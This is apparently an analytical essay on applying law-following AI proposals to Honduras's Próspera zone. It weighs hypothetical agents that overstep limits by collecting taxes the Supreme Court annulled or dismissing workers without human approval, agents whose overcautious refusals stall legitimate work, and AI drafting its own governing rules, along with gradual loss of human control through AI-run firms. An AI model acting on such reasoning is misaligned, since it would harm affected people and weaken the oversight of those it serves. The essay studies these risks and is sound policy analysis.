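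**Its own judgment.** O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law. It would read the annulment, the constitution's ban on retroactive laws and the agreement that promises the zone legal stability until 2064. It might accept the company's argument about retroactive laws, decide that the Supreme Court was wrong, and collect the taxes. A human lawyer may think that a court was wrong, but an agent that acts on this belief disregards a ruling of the country's highest court. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents acting on unorthodox conclusions could destabilise the legal order. Two developers' agents might also reach opposite conclusions on the same facts.

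It also matters how the agent interprets the 2024 ruling. An agent that reads it literally might find permission in the passages that protect existing investors, while one that reads it for its purpose would probably conclude that a court that annulled the whole regime did not mean to leave the regime's tax office working.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, because this ties the agent to a human authority. They compare this to American federal courts, which apply state law in some cases and, where that law is unclear, predict how the state's highest court would rule. By analogy, the agent should predict how the Honduran Supreme Court would rule. That court has already ruled against the regime, so the agent would almost certainly refuse.

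But the zone's code sends disputes to the Próspera Arbitration Center. An agent that acted on its predictions of how those arbitrators would rule would probably collect the taxes, since they apply the zone's code and the centre is a claimant against Honduras. Predicting the international tribunal's rulings would not help much, because awarding money would not make the prosecutor a lawful official in Honduras.

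Relying on predictions of court rulings raises another problem in a country where politics changes the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid an agent to count on bribing or threatening judges, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. They don't discuss replacing judges, which is neither bribery nor a threat. Both of the Honduran court's rulings on the ZEDEs followed a change of judges that suited the government of the day, and the party that created the zones has since returned to the presidency. A good forecaster might reasonably expect a friendlier court in a few years and collect the taxes now. To prevent this, the agent's designers would have to tell it to predict how the present court would rule and ignore the next election.

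American presidents can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether legally requiring AI agents to follow the law would interfere with that power. The zone's Technical Secretary could claim a similar power and issue an opinion that the prosecutor's office is valid. An agent that deferred to that opinion would collect the taxes, even though the official who gave it would be one of the people named in the criminal complaint.

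**A lawyer's advice.** An agent could ask a human lawyer in hard cases, though Lawfare notes that doing this for every legal question would make agents much less efficient. The principal would normally choose the lawyer, so the prosecutor would send the question to the zone's own counsel, who would probably give the answer the zone wanted.

A note in O'Keefe and colleagues' article quotes a suggestion from the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI could stay out of genuine constitutional crises and leave them to humans. By the same rule, the tax agent would refuse to help the prosecutor or to help Honduras shut the office. Refusing both sides is sometimes neutral, since a prosecutor with a few clerks could send 200 letters without any AI. But if agents did all the zone's tax work, their refusal would cut off its revenue, and Honduras would win the dispute without going to court.

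Whatever method it uses, the agent also needs to know how much legal risk it may run, since O'Keefe and colleagues would allow it some. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that Honduran courts would find the collection illegal and a 10 per cent chance that the zone's arbitrators would. Let *w* be the probability it assigns to the Honduran courts being the ones that count. The overall chance of illegality is then 0.95*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*) = 0.10 + 0.85*w*.

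An agent that refused anything with more than a 20 per cent chance of being illegal would refuse once *w* exceeded about 12 per cent. With a 50 per cent limit, it would refuse once *w* exceeded about 47 per cent. These probabilities are made up, but they illustrate that a cautious agent would refuse even if it thought the zone's arbitrators were very likely the proper judges.

Caution can also be exploited. If a small doubt is enough to stop an agent, anyone can stop a company's agents by filing a complaint that raises one. The Honduran government could do this to the zone, and a business could do it to a competitor.

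At present only people can commit usurpation, so it is unclear what the agent itself would be guilty of. The Fictive Approach treats the agent like a clerk who sends the demands after reading the Supreme Court's ruling, and such a clerk would find it hard to plead ignorance. Whether an AI system can know or intend anything in the legal sense is contested. Most participants at the Cambridge workshop favoured treating an AI's mental state, if it has one, as whatever best explains and predicts its behaviour. On that view, an agent that cited the annulment in its reasoning and then sent the demands acted knowingly.

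I would trust a prediction of the host state's highest court more than the alternatives in this case.

An agent that follows the courts' interpretation of the law is tied to an authority that exists whatever the parties want, and that neither the prosecutor nor the developer chooses. The drawback is that a few judges then control what every agent in the country does. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that randomly selected panels of judges from across the United States should hear disputes about the law governing agents. Honduras could do the same in its lower courts. But Próspera has a single default arbitration centre with a small bench, so one ruling there could change the conduct of every agent that followed the zone's code.

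### The host state's constitution and treaties

Defenders of law-following AI can reply that the host state's constitution and treaties always rank above a zone's code, so an agent that respected this order would ignore any zone rule that conflicted with them. This reply works in the tax case, because the Supreme Court has applied the constitution and the agent can read the ruling.

Checking the whole hierarchy of law works much less well when the host state agrees with the zone. From the approval of Próspera's charter in 2018 until the repeal in 2022, Honduran law itself deferred to the zone's rules, even on employment, and the Supreme Court had upheld the arrangement. An agent that checked every level would have found nothing to stop it from dismissing workers in the zone without human approval. A host state that has accepted money or jobs in exchange for a permissive law has no reason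 to object later.

Because of the annulment, an agent that carefully followed the zone's code in 2021 was, in hindsight, following a code with no legal force. No design can prevent this. The fair test is whether the agent followed the law as it stood when it acted, but that test lets a principal do a great deal under a doubtful law before a court annuls it.

Treaties are also an uncertain safeguard. Most bind states, so an agent would have to act as if they bound it too. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents might follow international human rights where domestic law violates them, and some legal scholars now write about "treaty-following AI". In Próspera, however, the promoter relies on treaties to defend the zone. An agent told to put treaties above national law might accept the argument that Honduras promised investors 50 years of stability, and so collect the taxes.

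### An AI asked to draft the code

Another reply is that AI systems will probably help to write a zone's rules, and could refuse to write a code designed to license harm. This is attractive because of a danger that Kolt and colleagues describe. If AI systems shape the law that governs AI systems, they are in effect writing their own law without any authority to do so. Kolt and colleagues compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. They suggest limiting the role of AI in lawmaking and keeping consequential legal decisions with humans.

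In a zone, this remedy may change little. Suppose the holding company asks an agent to draft a rule that allows software to manage companies without human approval. A human lawyer edits the draft, the company's human director presents it, and a human council votes for it. Humans have made every formal decision, but the party the rule was supposed to restrain has still written it.

A law-following agent would have no legal reason to refuse to produce the draft, because proposing a change in the law is legal almost everywhere. A refusal would have to come from some other value that the developer had given it. Kolt and colleagues want agents to respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter, so that they don't hunt for loopholes. This helps when an agent twists a protective law, but not when a code's purpose is to permit the harm, because an agent faithful to the spirit of that code would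 permit the harm more willingly.

A principal could also hide the purpose by splitting the work into separate requests. One could ask for a country that lets software sign contracts, another for a place with short notice periods, and a third for a jurisdiction with light reporting duties. Each rule would be real law somewhere, and no single request would look harmful. Only someone who read the finished legal code would see that it removed every point at which a human had to agree.

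The refusal would also be easy to work around. The zone wrote dozens of rules before ChatGPT existed, so lawyers can do this work without AI. Refusal would still make a permissive code slower and more expensive to write, which matters most to a principal that wants to revise its rules every week.

The deeper objection is that many voters and parties want fewer rules for business, and an agent that refused to help them draft a repeal would be taking a side in a legitimate political argument. It might be fairer for an agent to decline to draft a rule only when the rule would govern the client, the people it affects have no vote on it, and the client will not disclose its part in the drafting. All three conditions apply to the holding company if it keeps quiet, but the last would no longer apply if it put its name on the petition. Lobbyists in ordinary democracies also write rules for their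 own clients, so a developer would need to explain why a zone deserves stricter treatment. One answer is that a legislature can reject a lobbyist's draft and voters can replace the legislature, whereas Próspera's residents cannot yet vote out the council or repeal what it passes.

### Limits that do not come from law

The last reply is to give agents some limits that no law can remove. Kolt and colleagues want legal obedience to work alongside other constraints, and developers already impose some. Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included a principle against "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". A zone could legalise manipulation, but a model trained on that principle should still avoid it. OpenAI's rule that its models must comply with "applicable laws" gives less protection in a zone, because a principal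 there will argue about which laws apply.

Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are much less sure about a tax law that takes unfairly from most of the population, or from a minority too weak to change it by voting. Próspera's residents are close to being such a minority because they have little say over the taxes they pay, although they signed an agreement accepting the system before they moved in.

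O'Keefe and colleagues raise the objection that somebody has to choose the limits. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics concluded that developers were building their politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI developers a "very narrow slice of the global population". Partly for this reason, they prefer law to developers' values. But a zone's council is an even narrower group, so O'Keefe and colleagues' preference for law does not extend to Próspera's code.

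It would be dangerous for an agent to obey only the lawmakers it considers legitimate, as events in Honduras show. In June 2009 soldiers put President Manuel Zelaya on a plane to Costa Rica. The Supreme Court backed his removal and Congress swore in a successor, but the UN General Assembly called on states to recognise no government but Zelaya's. An agent running the Honduran treasury that week would have had to decide whose payments to make. If it had sided with the Supreme Court, it would have helped a government that almost no other country accepted. If it had sided with the UN, it would have defied both the Supreme Court and Congress. If agents from one developer had been working in several ministries, a single judgment about legitimacy could have settled who governed.

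Kolt and colleagues see the same risk in agents that choose which laws to follow. They warn that this discretion would make the law less clear and its application less equal, and would eventually erode the rule of law. Judges and prosecutors also exercise discretion, but each handles a limited number of cases and others can appeal or overrule their decisions, whereas copies of one model would make the same choice everywhere at once.

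Developers could avoid most of this by fixing the order of authorities in advance and publishing it. An agent might follow the law of the people its actions affect on matters such as dismissals, accept the rulings of the host state's highest court when a zone's validity is disputed, and observe a short list of prohibitions that no government can lift. Such an agent would ask a human before dismissing the wholesalers' staff and would refuse to collect the prosecutor's taxes. It would also have worked for the new government in 2009, because the Supreme Court supported that government. A published rule can be wrong in this way, but people can foresee the mistake and argue about it beforehand, which they could not do if each agent judged governments for itself.

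## How AI operations in a zone could weaken human control, inside and outside it

Even if agents accepted a zone's rules as law, this would matter little unless it affected more than the few thousand people who live or work there. That could happen if a zone funded by AI income stopped needing its residents, AI-managed companies based there ran businesses abroad, other places copied the zone's rules, or a rich zone gained influence over a poor host state. Nobody appears to have observed an AI operation in a zone doing any of these things. The evidence comes from older cases such as oil states, fruit companies and Chinese reforms, so applying it to AI is an inference.

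### A government that does not need its residents

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army encouraged many rulers to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. If AI took over these roles, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to care about voters.

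States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison to a zone funded by AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that a government with oil money can use it to keep the elite and the army loyal. Saudi Arabia and Oman are comparatively wealthy and spend heavily on their citizens, although *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI that makes the same comparison, wrongly claims that most citizens there, as in Venezuela, live in abject poverty. Saudis have free schools and hospitals but cannot vote their rulers out. An AI-funded zone might likewise treat its residents well and give them no say in how it is run.

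It is less clear that oil causes this. Oil exporters are less democratic on average, but Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Political scientists disagree about whether countries become less democratic as their oil income rises. Oil money may do more to keep existing rulers in power than to destroy working democratic institutions. If so, the comparison with oil is more worrying for Próspera than for Norway, because Próspera's residents have had little power from the start.

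Próspera's charter also gives residents their main powers only once the population is large enough, and a zone that earned its money from AI companies might never need that many residents.

Suppose a zone has 2,000 residents who pay an average of $3,000 a year in tax, and agent-run companies that pay 1 per cent of their combined revenue of $600 million. Each group contributes $6 million. If the companies grew tenfold and the number of residents stayed the same, the residents' share of the zone's income would fall from half to 9 per cent. The council could then lose every resident and keep 91 per cent of its income, without having broken any promise in the charter.

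The promoter could share the AI income with residents as a dividend. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution moves the problem elsewhere, because people who depend on a payment cannot easily oppose whoever pays it.

Residents' freedom to leave restrains a zone's government only if it minds losing them, and AI income would make it mind less. Supporters of Próspera can answer that residents chose to come and can leave, since ordinary Honduran territory is a short walk away. That is a good answer for people with savings and a foreign passport, but not for the villagers of Crawfish Rock, who were there before the zone. The promoter has offered the villagers work, but threatening to stop working would give them little leverage if agents and robots did the jobs.

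Honduras can also constrain a zone by threatening its human officials with prosecution. AI could remove this constraint, because a zone that used agents to register companies and collect taxes would have fewer people to threaten.

### Businesses abroad with managers in the zone

The holding company imagined earlier, with its forty food wholesalers, would affect far more people than live in Próspera. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into letting AI make more of their decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring. They do not discuss companies in zones that own firms abroad, so there is no direct evidence for extending their argument to this case.

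A company can gain control of another for much less than the price of buying all of it. If a company in the zone owns 51 per cent of a second company, which owns 51 per cent of a third, which owns 51 per cent of a fourth, the first company controls the fourth but its share of the fourth's value is only 0.51³, or about 13 per cent. It could therefore control a business worth about $7.5 billion with $1 billion of its own money and the rest from other shareholders.

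Companies already hold large foreign investments through subsidiaries in places such as Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, often with few employees there. The size of the place where a company is registered therefore does not limit how much it can own. It is still unknown whether software could manage such holdings well for years without human help.

How much control people lost would also depend on who was behind the agents. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between AI that concentrates power in a few people and AI that ends up holding power itself. If a human owner sets the aims, the wholesalers' staff have nobody to bargain with, but the owner can still change course. If the owner never intervenes and the agents reinvest the profits, nobody may be directing the business. Próspera's checks on who ultimately owns each company make this harder to hide, but an owner who has passed them is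 free to stop paying attention.

This route hardly needs a zone. A holding company in an ordinary jurisdiction can appoint a human director who signs whatever the AI agents recommend, and some firms already provide directors for a fee. Wherever the owner is registered, the wholesalers remain subject to their own country's labour and competition law, and many governments can block a foreign takeover. The zone would make a difference only if a country required humans to make the real decisions at the top of its own companies but let foreign owners ignore the requirement.

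Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Próspera could ask the companies it registers for both figures, which would show whether agent-run firms there control anything important.

### When a zone's rules spread

Shenzhen is the best example of a zone that changed its host country. China opened its first special economic zones, including Shenzhen, in 1980. *The political economy of special economic zones* (Moberg, 2014) reports that China tried out financial, labour and pricing policies in them, and that party leaders allowed these policies elsewhere once they seemed to work. It also reports that 92 per cent of Chinese municipalities had a zone of some kind by 2008. China Policy's *lexicon of national-level zones* (2018) counts seven full special economic zones and 219 economic and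 technological development zones at the end of 2017.

Local officials had strong reasons to copy Shenzhen. The party promoted them for economic growth, and under revenue-sharing contracts they kept part of the taxes they raised. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* follows 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 and finds that having a state-level zone was associated with about 20 per cent higher output, though not with permanently faster growth.

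Moberg describes a very different result in India, which had approved 580 zones by the end of 2010, 112 of them exporting. Many were used for land speculation, and some state governments discouraged new ones.

*Why No Chinese Miracle in Africa?* compares China with Ghana and formally models the difference. A minority of the elite who favour reform set up a zone, and its success increases what other officials can gain from reform, so more of them join. In the model, this can transform a whole country only if local governments control their own revenue and the elite is divided. Honduras has a divided elite, but its central government collects most of the taxes, so the model gives little reason to expect Próspera's rules to spread there. However, a comparison of two countries is only weak evidence for the model.

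The largest body of evidence concerns how governments learn from local trials. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 policy experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. Most were pilot schemes in selected places, and only some were in special zones. Their main findings were:

- More than 80 per cent of the experiments took place in areas that were better off than average. Officials' career incentives explain nearly half of this bias.
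- Local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area under trial, and this extra spending disappeared when the policy went national.
- Trials were more likely to become national policy when the local government happened to receive a windfall from land sales, which had nothing to do with the merits of the policy.

The central government did not fully allow for the advantages that trial sites had. A trial of agent-run companies in Próspera would probably have similar advantages, since confident firms would volunteer and the promoter would want them to succeed. Even with better selection, the trial could miss gradual disempowerment, which comes from most firms using AI at once. A hundred agent-run companies on Roatán could have satisfied customers and no visible effect on wages or elections. A government that copied the zone's rule because of that trial would learn about the harm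 only after the whole economy was operating under the rule.

In 1998, according to Moberg, Honduras declared all of its territory a "free zone area", which made customs benefits that had begun in zones available everywhere. The ZEDEs did not spread like this. PeaceLink's *Torna l'offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an article on an Italian campaign site, lists only two other zones that began operating, one for export factories and one for vegetables. Congress then repealed the ZEDE law. The state extended a tax benefit that barely reduced its control to the whole country, but rejected a transfer of law-making power that reduced its control a great deal.

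A permissive AI rule is more like a tax benefit than a grant of governing power. A legislature could let software manage companies without giving any promoter a council seat, and other states might follow for fear of losing business. When South Dakota abolished its limit on interest rates to attract Citibank, Delaware passed a similar law the next year.

Próspera could spread its rules without Honduras. Its website presents the model as a governance platform for use in other jurisdictions, and la diaria reports that it aims to "scale globally" and mentions a project in Africa. A second zone would be cheaper than the first because the charter, legal code and insurance scheme already exist, but each new zone still needs a willing government. Fernando García, who was Castro's commissioner against the ZEDEs, told la diaria that promoters look for weak states or for presidents who share their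 libertarian ideas. He is an opponent, but his description fits Honduras after the 2009 coup. There is better evidence of Próspera's ambition to expand than of its progress, and a project on a website does not show that a government has granted it any powers.

### A rich zone in a poor country

Economic power can buy political power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and public opinion. Honduras has an older and more direct example. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, financed the armed return of a former president, Manuel Bonilla, whose government then granted him land and tax concessions. In 1975 it emerged that United Brands, the successor to United Fruit, had paid a $1.25 million bribe to lower the export tax on bananas, and the army then removed the president.

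The banana companies were vulnerable because they needed workers. In 1954 about 25,000 United Fruit workers in Honduras went on strike for more than two months. The strike led to legal recognition for unions, and the country adopted a labour code in 1959. An AI operation with a few technicians could earn as much as a plantation without employing anyone whose strike would hurt it. The host state would then have a powerful company on its territory and no organised workforce to oppose it.

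Próspera has not had that kind of power. The zones did well while a friendly government was in office. PeaceLink reports that Congress widened their investors' tax benefits in May 2021 and that the Supreme Court set up a special jurisdiction for them the following month. Since the repeal, the promoter has also had an arbitration claim it can use to pressure the government.

Yet neither this claim nor political allies have restored the regime. Stone Cold Truth's *Próspera Under Attack*, a partisan newsletter article that supports the zone, complains that the new government is hostile even though Donald Trump endorsed President Asfura and Asfura's party created the ZEDEs. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, says he is open to a settlement but must enforce the 2024 ruling. It also reports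 that the judges unanimously found the zones unconstitutional and voted eight to seven to annul them from the start. The promoter lost by one vote on the most damaging part of the ruling, so modest influence over a host state's institutions could sometimes be enough to change such an outcome.

Próspera is still tiny beside the Honduran economy, which also makes the comparison with the banana companies unfair. But if a zone's AI companies earned $3.7 billion a year, that would equal a tenth of Honduras's output, and the government might come to rely on the zone's payments. Those companies could also leave more easily than a plantation could, because software and registrations move quickly, so a finance minister would have to take their threats to leave seriously.

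### Six hundred firms

By Erick Brimen's count, Próspera peaked at about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs, or roughly six jobs per firm and one job for every 3,000 Hondurans. Brimen told La Prensa that employment could reach 500,000 to 5 million within 10 to 20 years. The upper figure is close to half of Honduras's population of about 11 million, children included.

A promoter's forecast is weak evidence of how large a zone will become, because zones often fall far short of such forecasts. IGC's *Doing Special Economic Zones right* (2019) cites a government audit that found 284,785 jobs in India's zones, about 7 per cent of the 3.9 million projected. It adds that investment promotion agencies in 65 per cent of countries consider their own zones underused. Some zones do help nearby households, and VoxDev's *Special economic zones in Africa* (2025) reports gains in their wealth, utilities and education.

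Próspera is currently too small to have much effect on people's collective control through its own workforce. If all 600 of its firms handed their management to AI agents, the Honduran labour market would barely change.

Jobs are a poor measure of an AI company, however, since one with no staff could own a great deal. Roatán's electricity limits how many agents can run on the island, but not how many companies can register there and rent computing power elsewhere. Liberia became a major shipping registry although few of the ships ever call there. A better measure would be the value of the businesses that Próspera's companies control abroad, but there seems to be no public estimate of it. Próspera advertises $2.5 billion of projects in development, but that figure refers to plans.

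Large states matter far more than zones at present. One per cent of the American workforce is about 1.7 million people, nearly 500 times the number who worked in Próspera at its peak. A permissive rule in the United States would apply to those workers directly, without other countries having to recognise a disputed zone.

A zone could still influence large states indirectly. It could serve as a demonstration, with the biases that Wang and Yang found. Companies could also use it as a threat. A company that opposed a rule on human approval could tell legislators that it would move to Próspera if the rule passed, and some might believe it even if it did not intend to go. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been observed with AI.

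Several changes would make zones more important:

| Change | What it would make more likely | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A zone earns most of its income from AI companies | Residents lose influence over the zone's government | No known case |
| Countries accept foreign owners that have no human directors | Agents in a zone run businesses abroad | Largely untested |
| A national government adopts a zone's AI rules | Permissive rules reach a whole population | No known case; Honduras repealed its zone law |
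| A zone's payments become a large part of the host's budget | The host state defers to the zone | Próspera is far too small |
| Large states require humans to make major company decisions | Companies have a reason to move | Few such rules; Europe is phasing in oversight of high-risk AI |

The last change in the table, large states starting to protect human decision-making, would alter the answer most. While those states allow companies to hand their decisions to AI, hardly any company needs a zone to do so, and the loss of control would come mainly from ordinary law outside zones. If they protected human decision-making, a zone without such protection would become valuable, and more promoters and poor governments would want to offer one. Whether this undermined the protection would depend on how the rules were written. Companies could avoid a rule that covers only those registered in the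 country by registering elsewhere, but they would have little reason to leave if it covered every company employing or selling to people there.
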